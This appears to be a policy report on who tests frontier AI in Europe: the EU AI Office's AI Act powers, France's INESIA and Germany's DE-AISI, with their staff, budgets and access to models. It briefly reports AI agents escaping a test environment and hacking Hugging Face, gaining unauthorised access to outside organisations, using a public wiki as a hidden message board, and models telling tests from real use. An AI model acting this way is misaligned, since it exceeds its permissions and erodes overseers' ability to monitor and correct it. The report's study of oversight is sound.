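# France's INESIA and other national AI testing bodies alongside the EU AI Office

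## Who may test advanced AI models in Europe, and why two levels do it

Public bodies in Europe test advanced AI at two levels, EU and national. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its powers come from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Some national governments are also building their own institutes. France announced INESIA (Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle) in January 2025 to bring together the work of four existing public bodies. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up DE-AISI, its AI Safety and Security Institute, which began with staff from two federal agencies. Both are AI safety or security institutes (AISIs), government-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI, usually without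 regulatory powers. Many AISIs are modelled on the UK's AI Security Institute, which is outside the EU.

Testing at both national and EU level could give Europe capacity that Brussels lacks, but it could also leave Europe with several competing positions in international talks on test methods. To judge either possibility, readers need to know what such tests involve and who can run them.

### What an evaluation is and what it needs

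An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A simple example of a frontier model evaluation is the capture-the-flag task in cybersecurity. Testers hide a "flag", usually a short string of text, inside a computer system with a weakness. The model must find the weakness, exploit it and retrieve the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either retrieves the flag or does not.

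The AI Security Institute reported such a test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The US developer Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. A model can solve a task once and fail it the next time, so the testers averaged five runs. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

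The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has network access, and left open whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed another simulation, built around industrial control technology. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

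An evaluation like this needs skilled staff, who in this case had to design the 32 steps, estimate how long a human would take and work out where the model got stuck on the industrial simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute began building its team in November 2023 and, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, called it one of the largest of its kind in the world. Money and pay rules helped. The institute has £66 million a year and pays more competitively than the rest of the civil service, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

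Testing also requires computing power. Language models work in tokens, chunks of text a few characters long. Each attempt on the company network was limited to 100 million tokens, so ten attempts by a single model could use a billion. The model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit, and the AI Security Institute expects a higher limit would have improved it further. A tester with little computing power will therefore tend to underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

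The third need is access to the model. A public subscription allows some tests, but a model that refuses dangerous requests may still have the dangerous skill, and a tester who sees only the refusals will miss it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary, covers deeper access. Its signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), they commit to giving independent outside evaluators adequate access, for example to the model's internal activations, its written chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safety measures. However, a provider may go without outside evaluators if the model is as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if reasonable efforts to find evaluators fail. The commitment also does not single out public institutes as the evaluators.

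Pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before its release, is the most valuable kind of access because a warning can still change the release. But it has become somewhat less valuable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

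Finally, testers need to know about real threats, because without that knowledge even excellent programmers may build a difficult test that measures the wrong thing. The UK testers could say that their simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because they knew what defences real organisations run, and they work with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. Much of the relevant knowledge about biological and nuclear weapons is secret.

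### Regulator, institute, market surveillance authority

A tester's legal position determines how it gets access to a model. The AI Office is a regulator, and since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can request information and access to a model for evaluations, require measures against risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's global annual turnover. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. In practice, the office prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

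A scientific institute such as the DE-AISI has no such powers and depends on the developer's consent. Pralle and colleagues argue that this can be an advantage. A developer that shows an unreleased model to a scientific partner wants to be sure that the findings will not lead to a fine, and it can more easily trust an institute that cannot impose fines and does not pass confidential material to those who can. This is difficult in Germany because one of the two agencies behind the new institute, the Federal Network Agency, is also central to the country's AI Act enforcement. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should perhaps give the two agencies only general findings about risks, with nothing confidential about a particular developer. Some of what the institute learns would then never reach a regulator, and if it applied the same rule to Brussels, the AI Office would benefit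 less from the institute than one might expect from the number of European testers.

A market surveillance authority is also a regulator, but it is national and deals with products. The term comes from EU product safety law, where such authorities check goods already on sale. Under the AI Act, they check whether AI systems on the market obey the rules. For software that sorts job applications, an authority would examine the documentation, the human oversight and the treatment of applicants. Testing whether the underlying model could break into a company network is a separate task that requires different staff.

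### The division of labour in the AI Act

The Act divides the work according to the difference between a model and a system. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's text, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. A system is the finished application, such as a chatbot, a hiring tool or medical software.

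Article 88 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the European Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the duties of model providers, and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. A market surveillance authority that needs help with its own tasks may ask the Commission to use those powers, but cannot use them itself. The heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's legal category for the most capable models. The Commission's questions and answers on the Act explain that the law presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, or lift the presumption for a model above it. Providers in the category must evaluate their models, reduce the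 risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

National authorities do most of the supervision of AI systems, though less than the original Act foresaw. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model. The AI Office also takes over systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. So the AI Office supervises a developer's own chatbot, while a national authority normally supervises a hiring tool that an unrelated firm builds on the same model.

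In January 2026, Bertuzzi's *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* reported that Italy, Germany and others wanted to limit the Commission's new powers and exclude sensitive areas from them. Under the final law, national authorities still supervise some of the systems that developers build on their own models, including systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and systems that police and border authorities provide.

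The Commission's exclusive powers concern supervision and enforcement. An institute that evaluates a frontier model with the developer's agreement and then advises its own government does neither, so on a natural reading those powers do not prevent it from testing. Anyone with access may test a model, but under the Act only the AI Office can compel a provider to give access.

### Why national security stays with the states

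The stronger reason for a second level of testing is constitutional, since permission alone would hardly justify the expense. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state. Under Article 2(3) of the AI Act, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act likewise does not affect the states' national security competences, whatever type of body a state entrusts with the task. A government can therefore give the work to a civilian research institute or an intelligence service. In Germany, the National Security Council decided to set up the DE-AISI.

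The same paragraph excludes AI systems from the Act insofar as they are sold or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, so a commercial chatbot on general sale is still covered even if an army subscribes to it. A government also cannot exempt whatever it likes by calling it national security. An analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog describes a long history of member states claiming national security as their own domain and the EU's Court of Justice imposing conditions on those claims. These conditions probably matter less for an institute that tests and advises than for a police force that wants to use facial recognition, because a test report does not restrict anyone's rights.

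Pralle and colleagues also argue from the Act's definition of systemic risk. Article 3 defines it as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that has "a significant impact on the Union market" and can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to everything that companies build on it. The definition concerns the market of the whole Union, whereas a national government wants to know how exposed its own country is. If a model were unusually good at attacking a type of control equipment used only in one country's power grid, that country would face an emergency, but the AI Office would first have to consider whether the effect was large enough to count for the Union.

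The argument is sound but easy to overstate. The same definition covers risks to public security, and the Commission's own examples of systemic risk include large cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that escape human control. A security institute would choose almost the same list. A capture-the-flag test is also the same whether a national institute or the AI Office runs it, but they can use the result differently. The AI Office can order a provider to change the model, while a national government can warn its hospitals, harden its grid or brief its armed forces.

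The two levels may also examine different models. Pralle and colleagues want a national institute to cover specialised models that could cause harm comparable to that from general-purpose ones, such as models trained on genomes that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The AI Office's remit for general-purpose models might not cover these specialised models, however dangerous they were.

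### A shared purpose and two claims

The institutes take their common purpose from a short text that predates both INESIA and the DE-AISI. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, leaders representing ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They commended the creation of public institutions for AI safety research, testing and guidance, and said they would seek "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods. This could include sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, and exchanging evaluations or building them together. They also announced that they aimed to form a network, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The statement is not binding. It uses verbs such as "intend", "endeavour" and "may include", and Germany took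 two years to act on it. It lists the European Union separately from France, Germany and Italy, so both the EU and national levels were involved from the start.

Two claims about the arrangement are worth testing. One concerns what Europe can find out and the other concerns how others receive what it says, so both could be true.

One claim is that national bodies add testing capacity. An evaluation needs staff, computing power, access to models and knowledge of threats, and the claim holds if national bodies bring some of these that the AI Office would otherwise lack. Experts in this field are scarce, so staff add capacity only if the institutes attract or train people whom the AI Office would not have hired anyway. Computing power counts if it is available for large test runs, not merely present in the country. Evidence of added access would be a developer opening a model to a national institute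 earlier or more fully than to the AI Office. The claim looks most promising at the outset for threat knowledge, since intelligence and cyber defence are largely national tasks.

The other claim is that national bodies split Europe's technical voice, meaning the influence that expertise gives a government or the EU over shared test methods, standards and findings. Separate seats on international bodies are the easiest sign of a split to find, but also the weakest. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues lists advisory panel nominees from the EU, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, and these seven seats may amplify a shared European view just as easily as divide it. Differing positions are stronger evidence. Bertuzzi reported real differences, but they were about who should enforce the law, and governments can disagree about that and still agree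 on how to test a model.

Incompatible testing methods would do the most harm. If one European body gave a model 10 million tokens for a simulated attack and another gave it 100 million, they could publish very different scores for the same model, and its developer could quote the lower one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead*, a March 2025 brief on the AI Office and the UK institute, recommended consistent evaluation metrics and clear policies on who evaluates what. The need is at least as great within the EU, where a national institute and the AI Office may test the same model for the same public.

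## What the EU AI Office can test itself

The AI Office has stronger rights to test a model than any national institute in the EU, because it can demand access, while an institute has to ask. So far it has made little visible use of these rights. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and by early December its only publicly known formal steps towards model providers were written requests for information.

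### From written questions to a recall

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the office demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. A provider that gives false, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine under Article 101, even if it otherwise complies with the Act, as Cornelißen explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A provider that refuses access to its model also risks a fine. Fines are capped at 3% of worldwide turnover, or at €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

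*Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, gives the office the power to test. The office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, and it can test only if the information it collected under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at Union level. An investigation of systemic risks may follow a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that first met shortly before enforcement began. The office can do the testing itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

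Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and source code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can also ask for a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. It can ask to use the servers that host the model, to inspect and change the system's state mid-session, and to have every level of access that the provider's own employees have, presumably including access to versions with fewer safeguards.

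The regulation also covers some ways a provider could obstruct a test. The Commission can set minimum speeds and throughput, because a long test could otherwise take weeks. It can also order the provider to switch off logs of the testers' activity. A provider with access to those logs would learn which tasks the office uses and could train its next model to do well on them.

If a test or an inquiry finds a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission order the provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. Cornelißen notes that a structured dialogue usually comes first, where the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. In emergencies, the implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by taking interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for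 a fine. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, so an alarming test result alone would not be enough. A provider that had assessed a risk properly and reported it honestly might therefore be hard to stop quickly.

A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can also ask to see the Commission's file.

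### The first four months

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that providers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish breaches for another year. During that year, the office could learn from developers only with their agreement.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. According to Cornelißen, the letters went to more than 30 providers, most of them not yet in informal contact with the office, and dealt partly with safety and security and partly with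 copyright and transparency. The first round therefore looks more like an effort to gather basic information about the companies the office knew least than an investigation of the leading laboratories.

Meanwhile, the office began investigating incidents involving models from two leading laboratories. In July an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office first reviewed documents the companies had volunteered, found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the questions: how many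 incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

No evaluation under Article 92 was publicly known by early December. The office could be running one without having announced it, but it has to consult the Board first, so the national governments would probably have heard of it.

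The Commission and its critics disagree about this record. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that recalls were possible in extreme cases. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that the office had started enforcing the rules and was ready to take all necessary steps. A Commission official told Soares that the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

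In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy and safety, asked EU leaders to ensure that the AI Office's information requests lead to evaluations and, where necessary, to fines and removal from the market. They object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, such as those on computing power and the companies' own test results. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which has also pressed the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

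An incident in September supports the critics of self-declaration. OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks, but Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met this requirement.

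The critics have a weaker case on speed. To check compliance, the Act requires the office to ask questions before it tests, and four months is not long to send written questions and wait for the replies. But the office does not have to wait when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, and an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company is close to the Commission's own examples of one. If the office still has not opened an evaluation by the spring of 2027, the reason will more likely be caution or a shortage of staff than the law.

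Inexperience would not fully explain it either. The office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part of the International Network's joint tests in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). By September 2026, ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that supports the office's parent department in the Commission, was testing two frontier models. The office needs Article 92 only when a provider refuses access or offers too little.

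### More to supervise after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus changed the office's remit just as its powers over models began. On 2 August 2026, the office became the sole supervisor of AI systems built by the provider of the underlying model, and of those in very large platforms and search engines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. It now enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for those systems. For a large developer's chatbot, this means checking whether users are told that they are talking to a machine and whether the images it generates carry a machine-readable mark. Since 2 December 2026, the office has also had to enforce a new ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

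Besides critical infrastructure, justice and the police, the exceptions include systems that fall under EU product legislation and systems in certain financial institutions, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The same summary mentions new investigatory powers for the office.

None of this gave the office a new way to test a model. While the law was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the law's best-known provision, the delay to the rules for high-risk systems, did not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. The law helps testing indirectly, because a chatbot's safeguards are partly in the model and partly in the filters and instructions around it, and the office can now examine both without handing part of the case to a national authority.

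The drawback is more work for a small staff. The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, so some of that work will come later. Even so, checking the marks on generated images leaves specialists less time to design tests of whether a model can help build a weapon.

### People, money and computing power

The office's AI safety unit had about 40 people when enforcement began, and rather fewer technical specialists, though counts differ slightly. After the news about Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández,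 *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In July a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, with 38 in the safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) lists 36 people in the safety unit.

The UK's AI Security Institute had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, more than twice as many people as the AI Office's whole safety unit had a year later. This comparison draws partly on Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025. The AI Office then had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. By July 2026 it had 145.

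Transformer gives several reasons for the slow growth. Advertised jobs paid between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. EU pay scales leave little room to negotiate. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens. The office also faces pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this was more an unspoken political wish than a rule. At least two people had left the office for the UK institute that year.

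Senior posts were especially slow to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser, whose work includes testing models, closed in December 2024. At the end of July 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems.

Despite low pay, the safety unit attracted some good early recruits, including a researcher from Oxford and RAND, a Google employee and a specialist from the UK institute. A unit like this can do serious work on a few models at a time. Touzet recommends a similar focus. She counts only about 35 people on enforcement, so she thinks the office should concentrate on the handful of companies that build the most capable models.

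The Commission has asked for 38 more posts for the AI Office, but they depend on the 2027 EU budget. The safety and compliance teams together had 72 people in July, and would have 110 if they received all the new posts. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the two teams. Both targets are judgements about how much supervision Europe should want and cannot be derived from the Act, but the Commission's request shows that it also considers the present number too low.

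The AI Office's funding for testing is harder to establish. Transformer cites a figure of €46.5 million for the office from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and compares it with the UK institute's initial £100 million. Transformer does not say what period the €46.5 million covers, and the sum is for the whole office, most of whose staff do not test models, so it can't be read as an annual budget for evaluations.

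Computing power is the least documented of the office's resources. The Commission's July announcement mentions a new adviser, a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers, but gives no figure for computing power. The office may need less of its own because developers normally run closed models on their own servers, and the Commission can specify how fast those servers must respond to its testers. The office would need large machines mainly to test models that anyone can download, or if it took a copy of a closed model's weights. The implementing regulation's article on access does not specify who pays for the computing in a long test.

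Outside experts could make up for some of the missing staff. The Commission can choose them from a list after an open call, hire them through EU procurement, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. It must take into account any contract an expert has had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, which is awkward in a field where many testers gained their experience working for developers.

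The office is still settling how such outsiders should work. On 27 November it invited proposals for a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent testers work inside a company for an extended period with the access of an employee. The European Commission's *Call for participants* raises basic questions about who should count as qualified, who might grade the evaluators, and on what grounds a company may delay or black out parts of a report. These questions are sensible for a new method, and they suggest that a routine programme of such tests is some way off.

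### What a larger budget would not buy

A larger budget would not give the AI Office a national security mandate or a right to secret intelligence. The office can use Articles 91 and 92 against model providers, but not to question an intelligence service. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also allows any member state to withhold information if it considers the disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

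Governments may still share what they know, and some probably would if a model posed an urgent threat, but no publicly known arrangement gives the office this information regularly. The lack of one matters more for biological and nuclear weapons than for cybersecurity. Without secret knowledge, a tester may be unable to judge whether a model's answer about these weapons is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. Much knowledge about cyberattacks, however, circulates in public and among companies, and cybersecurity is also the safety unit's strongest area.

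The Act's scope may be another legal limit. Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to this summer's incidents. OpenAI's agent escaped from the company's own test. If the Act does not cover a model that a company is still testing in-house, the office could not compel access before deployment, however many staff it had, and would need the developer's consent, as a national institute does.

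The other shortages are matters of money and administration. More posts would allow the office to test several models at once, and a faster hiring procedure would lose fewer candidates. The citizenship rule is a legal limit, but it is part of the EU's staff rules, which legislators can change without amending the treaties. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is very small, and that many of those people prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels. While the rule stands, a national institute that can hire people of any nationality could recruit testers whom the AI Office has to turn away.

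## How France built INESIA from four existing bodies

France formed INESIA by bringing together four public bodies that already worked on cybersecurity, computer science, measurement and digital platforms, rather than recruiting a new team of testers. Two government departments steer them. Using existing bodies meant the institute could start quickly, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how large the institute is.

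### From a think tank's idea to a government announcement

In 2023 Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, called for investment in safe and trustworthy AI, and it later proposed a separate French authority for AI. In March 2024 the AI Commission, a government-appointed expert group, delivered 25 recommendations. Most were about research, training and the economy, but the commission also wanted France to build its own capacity to evaluate AI systems.

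The government took up only some of the commission's ideas. It did not adopt the plan to steer part of French household savings into innovation, as France's court of auditors, the Cour des comptes, notes in *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025). Evaluating AI, another of the commission's ideas, was much cheaper. In May 2024, LNE, the national measurement laboratory, and Inria, the national research institute for computer science, agreed to work on it together. France also endorsed the Seoul statement on AI safety science that month.

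Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, ten days before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Indiplomacy quotes her as saying that the institute would help people "use AI in confidence". In the government's dossier for the summit, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), the prime minister presented INESIA as a first in Europe. The UK institute was more than a year older, so INESIA was at most the first in the EU.

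The political situation probably favoured a modest design. The government had no majority in the National Assembly, which had brought down the previous government in December 2024, and parliament did not adopt the 2025 state budget until February. A new agency would have needed money and perhaps a law, and the government could not count on parliament to approve either.

### What the four members did before 2025

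LNE had the longest record of testing AI. According to LNE (2025), it had worked on AI measurement for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics by the time INESIA opened. To test a speech recognition system, for example, testers play it recordings whose exact wording they know. They count the words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, and divide the total by the number of words spoken. They can compare this error rate across systems, provided no developer has seen the recordings beforehand.

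Testing frontier models requires the same care in keeping test material secret and repeating measurements. But while a transcription can be checked against the one correct transcript, there is no known answer for how well a model could attack a network if a skilled person gave it better tools and instructions. LNE's 1,500 evaluations are therefore good evidence that it knows how to measure, but much weaker evidence that it can find the limits of a frontier model.

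ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, came to AI through its work defending systems against attack. In April 2024 it published recommendations on securing generative AI, addressed to the administrators, security officers and data specialists who run such systems in companies and public bodies, according to Campus Cyber's *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026). Protecting a chatbot from hackers is a different task from measuring whether a chatbot can hack, but ANSSI's knowledge of real attacks is useful for both.

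Inria brought researchers and, unlike the AI Office, can hire them from outside the EU. It also had international contacts through the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. It ran the forum's French expert centre and in 2024 signed an agreement with the Canadian and Japanese centres to set up a joint platform. According to the Cour des comptes, Inria had also begun working with the armed forces ministry on research with both civilian and military uses.

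PEReN, created in 2020, is a small team of data scientists who help ministries and regulators understand digital platforms, for instance how a service ranks the content it shows. They often have to examine a system from outside, with little help from the company that built it, much like someone testing an AI model without special access.

The four bodies already had ties with one another. At the Paris summit, ANSSI presented a document on the cyber risks of AI. It lists the signatories as 19 international partners and five French bodies: Inria, LNE, PEReN, CNIL (the data protection authority) and AMIAD (the defence ministry's AI agency). Neither CNIL nor AMIAD is a member of INESIA, although the institute's subjects include national security and CNIL has a clear interest in whether models memorise personal data. Membership has not mattered much in practice, as CNIL joined ANSSI, Inria and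 PEReN in December 2026 to release PANAME, free software that checks models for such memorisation (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*).

### Who decides what INESIA does

Two departments steer the institute together. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) works for the prime minister, coordinates security policy and oversees the protection of state secrets. The Directorate General for Enterprises (DGE), in the economy ministry, is responsible for industrial policy and supports French AI companies.

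The SGDSN and the DGE have more authority over some INESIA members than others. ANSSI is part of the SGDSN, and PEReN depends on the DGE for its administration and finances, so the two departments can instruct them fairly directly. Inria and LNE are public institutions with their own boards and managers, so the departments probably have to negotiate with them over how many people work on INESIA's projects, and when.

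The departments could also want different things. If INESIA found a serious weakness in a French company's model, the SGDSN would want to warn the operators of sensitive networks, while the DGE is supposed to support the company's growth. Even so, the DGE might not want to suppress the result. The Cour des comptes points out that evaluation and security matter for AI adoption and industrial policy, so the DGE has its own reasons to want tests that customers trust. There is no publicly known rule on which department makes the final decision on publication.

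INESIA's tasks also include helping to apply regulation, according to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, and its work supports the implementation of the AI Act. France has therefore combined testing with advice to regulators from the start, a combination that Pralle and colleagues wanted Germany to limit. INESIA cannot fine anyone, but a cautious developer would want to know which of its members advise authorities that can, and what information those members may share with them.

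### Legal status, staff, money and computing power

INESIA appears to have no legal personality. When the government announced it, Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) described its mission as bringing together existing specialist bodies. ANSSI describes it as a group of researchers and engineers from the four members. The members also publish under their own names, as ANSSI, Inria and PEReN did with the technical report on cybersecurity that accompanied INESIA's scientific day in December 2026.

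INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot sign contracts. A developer that wanted a confidentiality agreement before giving INESIA access to a model would have to sign it with the French state, or with Inria or LNE, which are legal persons. This is inconvenient but hardly a serious obstacle, since developers give models to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing even though it is part of a government department and not a separate legal person.

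The larger difference is that the UK institute has its own budget and technical team, while INESIA has no publicly known budget or headcount. Its members' combined staff would be a misleading measure of its size. Most ANSSI employees, for example, protect networks and respond to attacks, and would do so even if INESIA did not exist.

ANSSI also had little spare capacity when INESIA began. The draft budget for 2025 cut funding for coordinating security and defence from €438 million to €425 million. According to an opinion by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, the SGDSN would lose €8 million, which would affect ANSSI and the service that watches for foreign interference online. The full opinion describes staffing as stagnant and says that ANSSI might have to adapt to carry out its new missions in 2025. The senators were looking at the agency's whole workload rather than at INESIA, but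 with a flat headcount, the hours that ANSSI's specialists spent testing models had to come from their other work.

In December 2026, the government announced a €200 million cybersecurity plan. About €130 million is for AI in digital defence, and the rest is for areas such as telecoms security and quantum-resistant encryption, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : 130 M€ fléchés vers l’IA défensive* (2026). INESIA's members could benefit, because using AI to defend networks requires some of the same skills as testing what AI can do to them. It is unclear whether any of the money is for INESIA itself.

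France has a public supercomputer for AI research, Jean Zay, and has been building a much larger one, Alice Recoque. The Cour des comptes reports that the country aims to increase its public computing capacity sixfold. It also warns that demand is growing far faster than supply, including demand for running finished models, which is most of what testers do. No part of either machine is publicly known to be reserved for INESIA, so long tests of models that anyone can download would have to compete with other research for computing time.

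### The plans for 2027 and Inria's €13.5 million programme

INESIA presented its most recent programme at the scientific day on 7 December 2026. ANSSI lists five priorities for 2027. The institute wants to strengthen its evaluation methods and develop French expertise in adversarial methods, which means deliberately attacking a model to find where its safeguards fail. It also plans to follow the diagnosis of AI incidents, work more closely with other French evaluators and increase technical cooperation with institutes abroad.

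The emphasis on adversarial methods makes sense for an institute whose most experienced tester comes from metrology. A laboratory can measure precisely how often a model answers a fixed set of dangerous questions and still miss a phrasing that gets around the model's safeguards. The interest in incidents is also timely after this summer's break-outs by AI agents, though only the developer holds the records needed to establish what happened in such cases. ANSSI's list gives no funding amounts, deadlines or numbers of tests, so it will be hard to tell at the end of 2027 whether INESIA has done what it planned.

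In September 2026 Inria launched a separate €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. According to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), the programme is part of Inria's work as the national programme agency for digital research and part of France 2030, the state's large investment plan. In its agency role, Inria organises research for the whole country, including in universities and other institutes.

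The €13.5 million is not INESIA's budget, although Inria is a member and the programme covers the same subject. Inria runs the programme under its own mandate, and neither the SGDSN nor the DGE is known to direct it through INESIA. The money funds research, which should produce better methods and more people who know how to use them, and INESIA could then draw on both. It does not pay for a permanent team to test each new frontier model in the week it appears. Even if Inria spent the whole sum in a single year, it would be less than a fifth of the UK institute's annual budget.

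The programme's funding also has an end date, as is usual for research programmes. The Cour des comptes criticises this way of funding AI research. It wants France to move away from repeated calls for projects and let universities and research bodies know their funding several years ahead. This advice is particularly relevant to evaluation, because good testers take years to train and can leave for an AI developer at short notice.

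### The case for a light federation

The obvious advantage of using existing bodies was speed. INESIA had people, laboratories and professional contacts on the day it was announced, while the AI Office needed more than a year and a half to fill a single senior scientific post. Money for a new body might also have sat unused for some time, judging by France's record on AI policy. The state planned to spend €1.1 billion on the 2023–2025 phase of its AI strategy, a third less than it had first announced, and had paid out only 35% of that amount by the end of June 2025. The Cour des comptes attributes the low spending to the slow start of most of the schemes.

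Existing bodies also have knowledge that a new one would take years to build. ANSSI knows which weaknesses attackers exploit in France, and LNE knows how measurements go wrong. A separate authority could have hired some of their experts, but that would have removed them from the organisations where they keep their knowledge current. Because the field has so few specialists, it may well be better for existing bodies to lend them than for a new authority to hire them.

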